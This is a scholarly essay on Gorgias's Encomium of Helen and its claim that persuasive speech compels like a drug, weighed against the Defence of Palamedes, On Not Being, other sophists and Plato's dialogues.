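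Anyone who had been through one of these cures would have understood the comparison. A patient can refuse a drug, but once he has drunk it, his opinion of it does not change its effect. Gorgias says only that drugs have different effects and that some heal while others kill. But his defense of Helen also depends on drugs working whether or not the patient agrees with them, since otherwise they would be a poor model of compulsion.

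In section 14, Gorgias sorts speeches only by their effect on the hearer. A messenger who correctly reports that the enemy has landed and a nurse who tells a child about monsters both give speeches that frighten. Gorgias has no separate class for speeches that offer reasons or for true ones, and a speech can cause pain or give comfort whether or not it is true. He says in his opening sentence that truth is what best suits a speech, so truth may make a speech better, but he does not say that it makes a speech effective.

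This leaves Gorgias without a way to tell a remedy from a poison in advance. Doctors had one, at least in theory, because they understood health as a balance and could ask whether a drug would restore it. Gorgias says that wisdom is what best suits a soul, so he could have defined a healing speech as one that makes its hearer wiser, but he does not. An honest adviser and a seducer may both give speeches that delight, and on his account they differ in their results, which Helen could not know until she reached Troy.

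Gorgias calls one sort of persuasion evil, which implies that another sort is not. Futter thinks it natural to connect the evil with deception, which is plausible because section 8 begins with speech that persuades and deceives the soul. But a doctor's poison kills whether or not the doctor lied about it, so Futter has to add deception to the drug comparison, and Gorgias never explains how deception is related to it.

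### Astronomers, courtrooms and philosophers

In section 13, Gorgias extends his claim about poems and spells to reasoned argument. He says that persuasion can stamp any impression on the soul, and his examples are astronomers, courtroom speakers and disputing philosophers, who all argue for what they say. This answers the objection that Paris did not chant at Helen but presumably gave her reasons to leave Sparta, which she could have considered.

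Gorgias says that astronomers replace one opinion with another and so make incredible and obscure things appear to the eyes of opinion. He names nobody, but the philosopher Anaxagoras, who lived in Athens for many years, held that the sun was a fiery stone larger than the Peloponnese. The sun looks like a small bright disc, so a listener who believed Anaxagoras had given up the evidence of his own eyes for a claim he could not check.

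Gorgias's example of a skilfully written but untrue speech that sways a crowd comes from courtroom contests. He describes these contests with an adjective formed from *anankē*, necessity. Kennedy translates the phrase as "logically necessary debates", but Futter takes it to mean lawsuits, and the mention of a crowd makes this more likely. The adjective would suit a trial because a defendant has to take part. Still, a listener who heard it just after Gorgias had compared persuasion with necessity might well have connected the two.

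Finally, the philosophers show off their quick thinking, and their disputes reveal how easily people's opinions change. One speaker convinces the audience of something, and the next convinces them of the opposite.

Gorgias treats these cases as further examples of the power he found in poetry, and he describes them with the same two Greek verbs. In section 8 speech removes pain and produces joy, and in section 13 the astronomers remove one opinion and produce another. Changing someone's opinion about the sun is apparently the same kind of operation as changing his mood. If so, reasoned argument acts on the soul as poetry does. We normally distinguish a speaker who informs his listeners and leaves them to judge from one who works on them until they give way, but Gorgias describes both as removing one opinion and producing another. An accuser can then no longer reply that Paris merely gave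 Helen reasons, because giving reasons would be a way of overpowering her.

Fountoulakis and Simos (2026) similarly argue in *Gorgias' Rhetorical Thought* that persuasion, for Gorgias, works by forming and changing beliefs, not by giving people access to the truth. This fits section 13 well, though it does not follow that the resulting beliefs are false. Anaxagoras also taught that the moon gets its light from the sun. A listener who accepted this replaced a false opinion with a true one, and he may have noticed no difference between accepting it and accepting what Anaxagoras taught about the fiery stone.

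The strongest point in favour of Gorgias's treatment is that being convinced by a good argument usually feels the same as being convinced by a clever bad one, so people cannot tell from the feeling which has happened to them. But the process may be different. Someone who understands why the moon's light must come from the sun can answer questions about it and notice when a later speaker gets it wrong, while someone who only admired the speaker can do neither.

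Gorgias also chose his examples with care. The astronomers' conclusions are hard to believe, the courtroom speech is untrue, and the philosophers' opinions do not last. He gives no example of an argument that persuades because it is good, so he has shown that arguing can work like a spell, not that it always does. The example of the philosophers may even count against him. If a second speaker can undo what the first has done, the first speech did not have a very firm hold on its hearers, and an opposing speech might have changed Helen's mind.

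### How feeling could produce belief

Gorgias mentions pleasure, emotion, opinion and necessity, but never says how they combine to persuade anyone. In *Gorgias and the Psychology of the Logos* (1962), Segal proposed what became the standard answer, that persuasion has two stages. The listener first takes a passive, aesthetic pleasure in the words. This pleasure allows the speaker to arouse an emotion such as fear, pity or boldness, and the emotion drives the listener to act. On this account, Paris would have charmed Helen with the way he talked, which would have allowed him to arouse a strong emotion in her, presumably love, and love would have driven her to board his ship.

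Segal's account has some support in the text. In section 14 Gorgias lists pain and delight first and then fear and boldness, the order that Segal's two stages require. The account also explains why Gorgias took such trouble over rhyme and rhythm. In section 8, however, the emotions come in a different order, and Segal had to suppose that Gorgias varied it deliberately. Spatharas thinks that Segal sometimes reads too much into the wording. For example, Segal inferred from the phrase "increase pity" that the soul must already contain some pity before the speech arrives. Spatharas finds this too subtle and agrees with MacDowell that Gorgias merely wanted to vary his verbs.

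Futter's main objection is that Segal explains how speech persuades people to act but not how it persuades them to believe. A person can come to believe that the sun is a stone without wanting to do anything about it. In Segal's account, the listener enjoys the words, feels an emotion and acts, but never comes to believe anything. Yet Gorgias repeatedly says that speech changes *doxa*, which concerns how things seem to people rather than what they want. All three cases in section 13 are about belief. The speech itself also aims at belief, since Gorgias wants his audience to think that Helen is innocent, whatever they do afterwards.

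The objection is convincing, although Futter concedes that Helen's own case is one of action. Segal's account has another weakness. If Paris's speech worked by making Helen fall in love, then speech and love are no longer separate causes in her defence. She would have left because she was in love, and speech would only have been Paris's means of causing that love. The argument about speech would then be no stronger than the argument about love.

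Futter explains belief through illusions, which present something false as true. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Futter suggests that a speaker can do something similar with values. The sound and rhythm of a speech give a pleasure not tied to any particular idea in it, and this changes how everything in the speech seems, much as one's face in the mirror looks different on a good day and a bad one. Within this general mood, the speaker arouses emotions about particular people and things, so that one seems frightening, another noble and a third base. Futter calls these value-appearances, and they are illusions when the thing lacks the value it seems to have. As in his account of pity for Helen, the feeling comes first and the judgement follows from it.

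This explains how pleasure and emotion could affect opinion, which Segal's account did not. But the comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines raises a difficulty. As Futter says, the lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. So a speech could make Troy appear wonderful without making Helen believe that it is, and she might resist at this point. Gorgias could reply that people can measure the lines, whereas Helen had no way to check Paris's claims. That is a fair reply about Troy, but it means that her ignorance explains much of what he attributes to speech.

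Futter also has to include reasoning in his account, since Gorgias promised at the start to use it to clear Helen. He takes up Calogero's 1957 suggestion, which Calogero did not develop, that the power of the "lord" includes the force of reason as well as that of poetry and spells. On its own, this idea explains why philosophers appear in section 13 and why Gorgias can speak of necessity. But it does not explain why he compares speech with drugs and sorcery, or how an untrue speech persuades a crowd. It is also an odd defence of Helen, because if Paris's reasons compelled her by being good, she was right to go and would need no excuse.

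Futter's own version avoids this by treating the force of reason as one more appearance. Futter says that people following an argument experience a kind of fit between the premises and the conclusion. If Brutus is taller than Julius and Julius is taller than Anthony, the conclusion that Brutus is taller than Anthony seems to fit the premises. If someone argues that Darwin's theory is true because it is possible, listeners feel a gap. Futter compares this with the way a picture can look right or wrong. On this view, a bad argument can seem to fit when it does not, especially to an audience already enjoying the speech.

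Futter's evidence for attributing this to Gorgias is indirect. Gorgias presents the philosophers' disputes as continuous with courtroom speeches and poetry, and earlier philosophers such as Zeno and Melissus had used the word *anankē* to mark what follows from an argument. Aristotle later treated proof as a means of persuasion distinct from the speaker's character and the audience's emotions, and said that people are most fully persuaded when they think something has been demonstrated. Futter thinks Gorgias drew no such distinction, and section 13 makes this believable. Futter's account helps us understand what it would be like to be taken in by a bad argument, but he leaves for another occasion the question of exactly how speakers create the illusion that a conclusion follows.

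Łapiński starts instead from the body, arguing that Gorgias treats soul and body as a unity in which each affects the other. For example, words that cause pity in the soul make the body weep, and the sight of a beautiful man fills the soul with desire. Greek poets had described feelings this way long before Gorgias. Łapiński cites Sappho, who lists a pounding heart, a failing voice and ringing ears among the symptoms of her fear. He also contrasts Gorgias with Socrates, who ranked the soul above the body and, in Łapiński's view, had little to say about emotion.

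His reading makes the drug comparison seem less fanciful. If soul and body constantly affect each other, it is not strange that words can make a person tremble, or that Gorgias describes this in medical terms. Even the word in section 9 for what the soul undergoes, a form of *pathos*, has medical associations. But the unity of soul and body explains belief no better than Segal's two stages did. It applies both to Ion's audience, who weep, and to Helen, who leaves her husband, and the defence depends on the difference between them. Łapiński also appeals to human ignorance, which makes listeners easy to manipulate, and to the pleasure people take in poetic prose.

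None of these accounts explains why a speech persuades one listener but not another. Greek doctors expected a drug to affect patients differently, which is why the writer of *On Diseases II* shortens the course of whey for a weak patient. Gorgias's proportion allows for such differences, since he relates speech to the condition of the soul, which can presumably vary, but he doesn't describe the condition of Helen's soul.

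## Whether Gorgias and other sophists held this view

Gorgias described the power of speech while defending Helen, and an advocate may make claims he doesn't believe. The seven sections on speech are therefore not enough to establish whether he believed that speech overpowers people, or whether other sophists did. We also have his other works and a few reports about his contemporaries, most of them late or unfriendly.

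### Protagoras, Antiphon and Thrasymachus

The closest parallel to Gorgias's comparison of speech to drugs is in Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. 1921), where Socrates imagines how Protagoras would defend his best-known doctrine. Protagoras held that each person is the measure of what is and what is not, so whatever seems true to someone is true for that person. On this view, when food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one, neither is wrong.

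This seems to leave a sophist with nothing to teach. In Socrates's account, Protagoras answers that a sick man is in a worse condition than a healthy one but is not mistaken, and that a doctor can change his condition with drugs. A sophist does the same for a pupil's soul with words. The pupil's new thoughts are better than his old ones, "but in no wise truer". Good orators do this for whole cities by making what benefits a city seem right to it. Protagoras adds that a sophist who can train pupils this way deserves his high fees.

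Gorgias gave no way of telling a healing speech from a poisonous one, but for Protagoras a speech heals if it leaves the hearer's soul in a better condition. It is less clear who decides what is better. If each person is the measure, Helen judges for herself, and on the voyage to Troy she presumably thought that Paris had done her good. Gorgias also says that speech persuaded and deceived Helen's soul, whereas Protagoras holds that nobody ever thinks anything false, so no speech can deceive. Nothing in Protagoras's defence suggests that a pupil could not resist being treated with speech.

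We cannot be sure that Protagoras ever compared speech to drugs. He had been dead for about fifty years when Plato wrote the dialogue, and Socrates presents the speech as what he imagines Protagoras would say. Afterwards Socrates remarks that Protagoras would have defended himself far better if he were alive. He later worries that he has no authority to make concessions for Protagoras, and returns to Protagoras's own statement, which covers only how things appear to each person. Plato tries to be fair, and even has the imaginary Protagoras scold Socrates for scoring points off a frightened boy, but he is building up the doctrine in order to refute it. Plato may have invented the comparison himself or taken it from Gorgias.

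If the stories about him are true, the Athenian Antiphon put the comparison of speech to a drug into practice. The fullest version is in *Vitae decem oratorum* (trans. 1936), a collection of short lives of ten orators. In this version, Antiphon invented a method of curing distress, set up a room near the market-place in Corinth, and wrote on the door that he could cure people with words. He questioned his visitors to find the cause of their trouble, then consoled them. He eventually decided that this work was beneath him and took up oratory.

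*Antiphon in the New Millennium* (Takhtajan 2022) collects the other reports. An anonymous biographer adds that Antiphon charged for the treatment. Philostratus, who wrote in the Roman period, says that Antiphon announced lectures that could drive out any grief, however terrible. The scholar Rudolf Kassel noticed that Philostratus's word for these lectures recalls the drug that Helen mixes into a drink in the *Odyssey* to take away sorrow.

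These are poor sources. The *Lives* survive among Plutarch's works, but their translator, Harold North Fowler, is certain that Plutarch did not write them. Fowler complains that the writer hardly distinguishes anecdotes from matters of importance, and thinks the writer confused several men called Antiphon as one person. The writer also reports three different accounts of Antiphon's death. The story of the clinic may come from Caecilius, who lived about four centuries after the events.

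Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Gerard Pendrick, who edited the fragments of Antiphon's treatises, thinks a comic poet or a later storyteller probably made the clinic up. John Morrison compared it to the Thinking-Shop that Aristophanes invented for Socrates in the *Clouds*. Takhtajan thinks the clinic existed and replies that the sceptics have no real argument, only a feeling that it looks too much like modern psychotherapy. *Notes on pseudo-Plutarch's Life of Antiphon* (2009) also defends the biography as a reliable record of an older tradition. Still, given the gap of four centuries, it should be up to the believers to prove their case, and Takhtajan himself knows of no other such practice in antiquity.

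Even if Antiphon's clinic was real, it would support only part of what Gorgias says. It would show that Antiphon thought words could remove pain, as Gorgias claims in section 8. But Antiphon first found out what was wrong with each visitor, which Gorgias never does for Helen, and Antiphon's visitors came because they wanted the words to work. Gorgias's defense of Helen depends on what speech can do to someone who has not asked for treatment.

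The third report, from Plato's *Phaedrus* (trans. 1914), concerns crowds. Socrates lists the well-known teachers of speaking and their inventions, and gives the prize for tearful speeches about old age and poverty to "the mighty Chalcedonian", the sophist Thrasymachus. According to Socrates, Thrasymachus was also a genius, "as he said", at making a crowd angry and then soothing it with his charms, and nobody was better at starting a slander or getting rid of one.

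Plato is making fun of these teachers, so we should expect some exaggeration. In the same list he has Gorgias valuing probability above truth and making small things seem great. But "as he said" suggests that Plato was repeating a boast Thrasymachus had really made. The boast is close to the *Helen*, where Gorgias also describes speech as enchantment and says that it can both frighten people and calm them. Thrasymachus sold lessons in these skills, so he had the same reason as Gorgias to advertise them.

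Together, the reports make it likely that teachers of speaking often compared their work to medicine or magic. But there is no record of Protagoras, Antiphon or Thrasymachus claiming that a persuaded person could not have resisted, or was not to blame for what he did.

### The plaything

The most obvious reason to doubt that Gorgias meant what he wrote is that he ended the speech by calling it a plaything. In Barnes's translation, he says he wanted it to be "an encomium of Helen" and a "plaything for myself". The Greek for "plaything", *paignion*, is the last word of the speech and comes from the word for playing.

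Greek intellectuals enjoyed arguing for absurd conclusions. Barnes mentions speeches in praise of salt, mice, pebbles and death, some of them by pupils of Gorgias, including Polycrates, who praised mice. A young man in Aristophanes argues that a son may justly beat his father, and a sophist in Plato argues that someone's father is a dog. Audiences admired the cleverness of such arguments without believing them. If the *Helen* is a speech of this kind, it gives us little reason to think that Gorgias really believed speech was irresistible.

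But Gorgias also used jokes to make serious points. Aristotle reports his advice to meet an opponent's seriousness with humour and his humour with seriousness. Aristotle also preserves a pun that Gorgias made about the city of Larisa, where craftsmen make pots and, he said, "Larisa-makers" make citizens. The joke raises the serious question of whether a city can make someone a citizen or whether he has to be born one. Barnes observes that Gorgias raised such questions without answering them, and regards the account of speech in the *Helen* as a playful and provisional sketch. This seems sensible, since Gorgias could have played with the idea because he found it interesting, without having decided whether it was true.

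Rodriguez (2019), in *Untying the Gorgianic 'Not'*, suggests that Gorgias may have called the speech an amusement to make his listeners question its argument, which seems to prove that nobody is ever to blame for anything. They would then go back and ask whether his four causes covered every possibility. On this reading, Gorgias deliberately left out the possibility that Helen simply decided to go, and expected his best listeners to notice. The reading is attractive, but we could excuse almost any mistake in the speech in the same way.

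On another reading, the joke is at Helen's expense. Gorgias excuses her because she had only opinion to guide her, which puts her among the ignorant majority. Yet he says in his first sentence that wisdom is what best suits a soul, and he then says it is as wrong to praise what deserves blame as to blame what deserves praise. A woman without wisdom is a poor subject for an encomium, so the praise turns into blame. The listener is meant to notice this and so prove himself wiser than Helen was.

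This reading explains the opening, which otherwise has little to do with the defence. It also gets some support from the *Defence of Palamedes*, where Palamedes argues that if he is wise, he has done nothing wrong. If this reading is correct, Gorgias claimed much less power for speech than he seems to, because a wise listener could resist it. But it is hard to see why he would reproach Helen for relying on opinion when he thinks nearly everyone has to.

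If Isocrates was writing about Gorgias, he was an early reader who did not treat the work as a mere joke. In his own *Helen*, from about 370 BC, he praises "him who wrote of Helen" for choosing such a distinguished woman, but points out his slight error in calling a defence an encomium. Isocrates doesn't name this writer, and *The Identity of Gorgias in Isocrates' Helen* notes that scholars have "long assumed and hoped" that he meant Gorgias. The description fits Gorgias, although Isocrates names him near the beginning of the same work without connecting him with Helen.

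Just before this passage, Isocrates mocks people who praise bumble-bees and salt. He prefers the writer on Helen for choosing a worthy subject, so he evidently didn't class the speech with these mock encomia. He also says that the speech is really a defence, not an encomium. Someone who praises a thing normally wants us to share his admiration, whereas a defender only wants us to acquit. If the speech is a defence, Gorgias may have exalted speech only because Helen is less to blame if what persuaded her was more powerful.

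Futter thinks the speech is better described as an encomium of *logos* than of Helen, and Gorgias had his own reasons for praising speech, since he taught it for money. Segal, whom Futter quotes, suggested that the *Helen* may have served as a formal statement of what Gorgias's art aimed at and how it worked. An ambitious young man who heard that a speaker could stamp whatever he liked on the souls of a jury would want to learn how. Gorgias would then have wanted people to believe his claims about speech, whether or not he believed them himself. The speech is an awkward advertisement, though, because Gorgias says in it that the persuader does wrong. His pupils would be paying to learn to do what Paris did, although perhaps this did not put them off.

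Gorgias's mention of persuaders who mould a false speech is odder still. If he means all persuaders, he is accusing himself. Even if he means only some, as Spatharas thinks, he is warning listeners about persuasion while persuading them, and those who take the warning seriously will be harder to persuade. This does not prove that he was joking, because a speaker can still deceive an audience he has warned, as a conjuror does.

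### An innocent man who distrusts words

In the *Defence of Palamedes*, Gorgias speaks for a man who has only words to save him. Palamedes is serving in the Greek army at Troy when Odysseus accuses him of betraying it to the enemy. In the legend, Odysseus had forged the evidence and the Greeks put Palamedes to death. An audience who knew the story would have known throughout the speech that he was innocent and would lose.

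Palamedes argues that the crime was impossible. He would have had to talk to a Trojan, but they had no common language, and an interpreter would have been a witness. Even if they had managed to talk, they would have needed a guarantee, and nobody trusts a traitor's oath. A small payment would not have been worth the risk, and the several men needed to carry a large one would also have been witnesses. At each step, he grants what he has just ruled out and argues that the next step was impossible too.

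At the end of Gorgias's *Defense of Palamedes*, Palamedes does not trust his argument. If speeches could make the truth about events pure and clear to listeners, he says, the judges could easily decide from what he has told them. Since speeches cannot do this, he asks the judges to keep him safe and take more time. Earlier he complains that the accusation has left him at a loss for words. He also refuses to use tears or the pleas of friends, which he says work on a crowd, and promises to teach the judges the truth without deceiving them.

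This limits the power of speech only in part. Palamedes doubts that words can make the truth plain, but he has no reason to doubt that they can mislead, because Odysseus's lies are about to get him killed. His fear fits what Gorgias says in the *Helen* about skilful but untrue speeches in court. If a speaker can make a jury believe anything, being innocent gives him no advantage. The judges have heard both Odysseus and Palamedes, and nothing in the two speeches shows which is true.

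Three other remarks are much harder to reconcile with the *Helen*:

- Palamedes asks how he could ever have made himself ruler of the Trojans, "by persuading or by compelling". He answers that they would not have been willing to listen and that he could not have forced them. He treats persuasion and force as different methods, and persuasion as one that people can refuse.
- He says that he did not need a bribe, because he is stronger than the natural pleasures and only their slaves need a lot of money. In the *Helen*, Gorgias argues that nobody can fight off love.
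- He warns the judges that if they condemn him unjustly, they will bear all of the blame and his accuser will bear none, since the decision is in their power. According to section 12 of the *Helen*, Odysseus would be the wrongdoer, and the judges he persuaded would be his victims.

The warning to the judges is the most damaging to the idea that Gorgias believed speech compels its hearers, because it holds the judges responsible if they are persuaded wrongly, while the Encomium excuses Helen for being persuaded. Palamedes needs judges who can resist a persuasive speaker, so Gorgias writes as though such people exist. But Palamedes is also pleading a case, so the contradiction does not show which of the two speeches Gorgias believed. It shows only that he was willing to drop the claim that speech compels when it would have hurt the defendant.

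### On Not Being

*A Philosophical Reading of the Defense of Palamedes* connects the speech with Gorgias's *On Not Being*, where he argues that nothing exists, that if anything did exist nobody could know it, and that if someone could know it he could not communicate it to anyone else. Gorgias grants at each stage what he has just denied, as Palamedes does in his defence.

The work is lost, and we know it from two summaries that often disagree. The better preserved is by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptical philosopher who lived about six centuries after Gorgias. The other is part of an anonymous treatise with many gaps. Rodriguez quotes a scribe who copied the treatise and protested in a note that the original was full of errors and that he was only copying what he saw.

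In Sextus's version, Gorgias argues for his first claim by listing the possibilities and disposing of each, as he does in the *Helen*. He says that anything that exists must be being, not-being, or both, and argues that it can be none of these. Rodriguez thinks that Gorgias deliberately switches between two senses of "not" in this argument, much as someone might go from "not all the roads are ploughed" to "all the roads are unploughed". If so, Gorgias knew how to hide a gap in a list of alternatives, which makes it a little more likely that he knew about the gap in the list in the *Helen*. But this evidence depends on Sextus having kept Gorgias's wording, and much of Sextus's vocabulary is later than Gorgias.

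The argument about knowledge is that people can think of things that do not exist, such as a chariot racing across the sea, so thinking of something does not show that it is real. The argument about communication, which matters most here, is that a speaker gives his listener only words, and words are not the things they are about. We see colours and hear sounds, and we cannot hear a colour. If Paris describes the walls of Troy to Helen, she receives only his words. In the anonymous summary, Gorgias adds that two people who hear the same word will not have the same thought, and that even one person will not have the same thought when hearing it at different times.

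Taken literally, this would ruin the defence of Helen, because Paris could not have told her anything. Barnes argues that the two works are still compatible. Near the end of Sextus's summary, Gorgias allows that if speech does exist, it must be quite unlike visible things, and people must take it in through a different organ. Barnes thinks this organ is opinion, through which speech reaches the soul in the *Helen*. Alexander Mourelatos had earlier based a similar theory on another passage, in which contact with a flavour or a colour produces words for it. He held that words act as substitutes for experiences. Barnes objects that this passage explains only how things produce words, not what words produce in a listener.

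Barnes's suggestion gives Gorgias a consistent position, that a speaker cannot convey facts but can change how things seem to his listener. The comparison with drugs would then be apt, since a drug does not inform a patient of anything. The position would also explain why Palamedes cannot get the truth across while Odysseus lies successfully. But this reading depends largely on one concession in Sextus's summary, and nothing in the *Helen* refers to that concession.

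Gorgias may not have meant the three claims seriously, since anyone who states the third is trying to communicate it. Barnes thinks that Gorgias was mocking the Eleatics, philosophers who taught that not-being is unreal, unthinkable and unspeakable, by arguing the same about being. Isocrates cites Gorgias's claim that nothing exists to show how easy it is to invent a false argument on any subject. If Isocrates was right, Gorgias did not believe what he argued in *On Not Being*, so it is not evidence that he thought the power of speech was limited. But he might also have argued that speech is irresistible without believing it.

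### Willing slaves

In Plato's *Philebus*, a young man named Protarchus says he often heard Gorgias maintain that the art of persuasion is far better than any other, because all things submit to it "not by compulsion, but of their own free will". In the Greek, which is stronger than this translation, persuasion makes all things its slaves.

Plato wrote the *Philebus* long after Gorgias's visits to Athens, and Protarchus's words are not a transcript. But Protarchus speaks as an admirer of Gorgias, and Plato does not turn the remark into a joke, so it is less suspect than the list of teachers in the *Phaedrus*. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the character Gorgias also promises that a persuasive speaker will have the doctor as his slave. Either Gorgias talked this way or Plato liked to portray him as doing so.

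Protarchus remembers Gorgias denying that persuasion uses compulsion. This seems to contradict the *Helen* directly, since Gorgias there likens the persuader to a man who uses force. Segal found this puzzling and thought Plato was probably exaggerating. Futter removes the contradiction with his distinction between belief and action. On his reading, the *Helen* is about beliefs, which people cannot help, and Protarchus's remark is about what they then freely do. But this leaves Helen open to blame for boarding the ship.

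A simpler explanation is that Gorgias described the same effect differently to different audiences. He could stress to prospective students that nobody would resist or resent them, and to an audience judging Helen that she had been enslaved. These descriptions are compatible, since a slave who is glad to obey is still a slave. In both cases he would have thought that a good speaker gets his way by changing what people want. Helen's accusers would dispute whether this counts as compulsion, and if Protarchus is reliable, Gorgias himself usually said that it does not.

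### What Gorgias probably believed

A rough test of whether Gorgias held an idea is whether it also appears in works where he argued for different ends. If he uses it only where it helps the person he is defending, he may have included it only for the sake of the argument.

Gorgias's distrust of opinion passes this test. In the *Helen* he uses the weakness of opinion to excuse a woman who relied on it, and in the *Palamedes* he uses it to attack Odysseus, who has brought a capital charge without knowing that it is true. He also seems to have believed that words can fail to match the facts. This idea appears in the *Helen*, in Palamedes's plea for more time and, if we can take it at all seriously, in *On Not Being*. There is little reason to doubt that he thought persuasion the greatest of the arts. He spent a very long life teaching it, and Plato twice has him or an admirer call it the greatest.

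The comparison with drugs is less certain, because it appears only in the *Helen*. But Gorgias did not strictly need it there, since he had already compared the persuader to a man who uses force, and it would have come naturally to him because his brother was a doctor. The passage about Protagoras and the stories about Antiphon suggest that other people found it natural too. Gorgias probably thought it worth saying about speech, though we cannot tell how literally he took it.

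Gorgias asserts the compulsion thesis only in the *Helen*, where the defence depends on it, and even there only in a damaged passage that editors have had to repair. Palamedes relies on the opposite view, and Protarchus remembers Gorgias stating it. There is similar reason to doubt that Gorgias thought a persuaded person deserves no blame, since Palamedes flatly denies this when he warns his judges. Both claims are in the *Encomium of Helen*, but we have no good evidence that Gorgias believed either of them.

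## Plato's line between teaching and persuading

Palamedes promises to teach his judges the truth without deceiving them, but Gorgias never explains how teaching differs from other ways of changing minds. Plato tried to explain the difference in his *Gorgias*, where Socrates questions a fictional version of the orator. This Gorgias has just given a display speech and is offering to answer any question, boasting that nobody has asked him a new one for years.

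Socrates wants to know what his art is. Gorgias says that it is rhetoric, the ability to persuade juries, councils and assemblies, and he accepts Socrates's summary that rhetoric produces persuasion and nothing else. Socrates then asks whether teachers persuade people too. Gorgias thinks they certainly do, since someone who teaches arithmetic persuades his pupils about odd and even numbers. He therefore has to say which kind of persuasion is his own, and at 454c–455a Socrates takes him through this argument:

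1. Learning something is different from believing it, because a belief can be false and knowledge cannot.
2. But people who have learned something and people who merely believe it have both come to be persuaded.
3. So there are two kinds of persuasion. One gives people knowledge, and the other gives them belief without knowledge.
4. Speakers in courts and assemblies give people only belief, since nobody could teach a large crowd about such important matters in a short time.

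Gorgias agrees to every step and so accepts the conclusion that an orator only makes a jury believe something, without teaching it about right and wrong.

Knowledge cannot be false, more or less by definition, but this does not show that teaching works differently from persuading. A juror who knows that the defendant is guilty and one who only believes it might have heard the same speech. Socrates's remark about time is more useful, because an Athenian trial was over within a day and learning what justice is takes longer. So even an honest speaker who knew the truth about justice could not have taught it to the jury.

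### What Plato accepts

According to an ancient story, Gorgias read Plato's dialogue and said that he had never said or heard any of it. *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (2024), a chapter in J. Clerk Shaw's guide to the dialogue, argues that this is misleading, because many of the ideas Plato gives him are in the real Gorgias's speeches. Plato's character and the real Gorgias both treat speech as a form of power that works on belief, and both think that most people have only belief to go on. In the dialogue, Gorgias claims that an orator will be more convincing than a doctor about health, but he admits that he means in front of a crowd. Socrates gets him to agree that this means people who do not know about health. An audience of doctors would find the doctor more convincing. This closely resembles section 11 of the *Helen*, where speech is powerful because people know so little.

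The chapter illustrates the idea with the debate in Thucydides about whether Athens should invade Sicily. Alcibiades spoke for the expedition, Nicias urged caution, and the Athenians preferred Alcibiades. The invasion ended in disaster. If the Athenians had known it would, Alcibiades could not have persuaded them to invade.

But Plato changes what counts as knowing. Gorgias's standard includes foresight, which hardly anyone has, so on his account nearly everyone is exposed to persuasion nearly all the time. Socrates talks about arithmetic, medicine and shipbuilding, which people can learn, so listeners could protect themselves by learning them. That would not have helped the Athenians much, since no expert could have told them for certain how the war would go.

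Plato also reverses Gorgias's view of what this power is worth. Gorgias's pupil Polus compares orators to tyrants, who can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. He also compares them to potentates, and the Greek word, *dynastēs*, is the one Gorgias had used for speech itself. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities. He argues that power is worth having only if it gets people what they really wish for, which is their own good, and that someone who does not know what is good for him can do whatever he likes and still harm himself. Polus could have replied that this changes the meaning of "power", since a tyrant who ruins his own life has still had his enemies killed. But the argument shows that Plato disagrees with Gorgias about the value of persuasion, since he accepts that orators can make ignorant crowds do what the speakers want but denies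 that this is an achievement.

### Cookery and medicine

Socrates gives his own account of rhetoric at 464b–465e. Body and soul can each be in good condition, and each can seem to be in good condition when it is not. Two genuine arts look after the body and two look after the soul. Each of them has an imitation, which Socrates calls a kind of flattery:

| | Genuine art | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
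| Body | gymnastics | cosmetics |
| Body | medicine | cookery |
| Soul | making laws | sophistry |
| Soul | justice, as courts administer it | rhetoric |

Offering to speak "like a geometer", Socrates puts the relation between them as a proportion:

rhetoric : justice = cookery : medicine

Socrates says that a cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body, but aims at pleasure and ignores health. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before an audience of children, or of men as foolish as children, the doctor would starve. Socrates also refuses to call cookery an art, because a cook cannot explain the nature of what he serves or why it has its effects. He has only a knack picked up by experience. In the same way, an orator knows what pleases a jury without knowing what justice is.

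Gorgias had compared speech's effect on the soul to a drug's effect on the body. Plato answers with a similar proportion, but compares rhetoric to food. A drug works whether or not the patient likes the taste, whereas people eat cake because they want it. If Paris's speech was like a drug, Helen could not help its effect once she heard it. If it was like cake, she went because she liked what he offered, and her accusers would say they blame her for just that. She might still have been deceived, like the children in Plato's example, about whether it was good for her.

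The comparison also provides a way to tell remedies from poisons, which the *Helen* lacks. Gorgias sorts speeches by their immediate effect on the hearer, such as pleasure or fear. Plato asks whether the speaker aims at the hearer's good and can explain how the speech will bring it about. A true speech can therefore pass this test even if it hurts, and giving delight is not enough to pass.

Plato's comparison of rhetoric to cookery is one-sided, though, as a description of what orators do. Thrasymachus was famous for making crowds angry, and Gorgias mentions speeches that cause pain and fear, whereas cookery aims to please. Plato could reply that an angry crowd enjoys its anger, and that speakers flatter their listeners by telling them they are right to feel it. This is often true, but it does not cover a speaker who persuades people to do something they hate.

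### Beliefs that run away

In the *Helen*, Gorgias calls opinion slippery and insecure, and he takes the disputes of philosophers as proof that people change their minds easily. Plato agrees, and in his *Meno* (trans. 1924) he has Socrates explain how to keep opinions from changing. Socrates starts with the example of a man who can guide others to Larisa because he has travelled the road. A man who has never been there but has the right opinion about the way is just as good a guide, as long as he keeps that opinion. Meno, who was Gorgias's pupil, then wonders why anyone should value knowledge more than right opinion.

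Socrates answers with the legend of Daedalus, a sculptor whose statues would run away unless someone tied them down. True opinions, he says, are like these statues. They do a great deal of good while they stay, but they soon leave the soul unless their owner ties them down "with causal reasoning", by working out why they are true. They then become knowledge and stay where they are. Socrates admits that much of this is guesswork, but he says the difference between right opinion and knowledge is one of the few things he would claim to know.

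If this is right, Gorgias drew the wrong conclusion from the philosophers' disputes. He saw one speaker after another change the audience's mind and concluded that speech is powerful. Socrates would say that the audience's opinions changed so easily because nobody had worked out why any of them was true. For example, Paris was a guest of Helen's husband, Menelaus. If Helen had merely picked up the opinion that it is wrong to run off with a guest, a clever speaker might have talked her out of it. If she had understood why it was wrong, she would have seen the flaw in his argument.

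In the *Republic* (trans. 1930), Socrates describes how people lose true beliefs. He is choosing rulers for an imaginary city, and he wants people who will never give up the conviction that they must do what is best for it. A false belief, he says, leaves us willingly, when we learn better. A true one always leaves us against our will, because nobody wants to be deceived about the truth. This can happen in three ways:

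- By theft, when time makes us forget the belief or an argument takes it from us without our noticing.
- By force, when pain or suffering makes us change our minds.
- By sorcery, when we change our minds under the spell of pleasure or out of fear.

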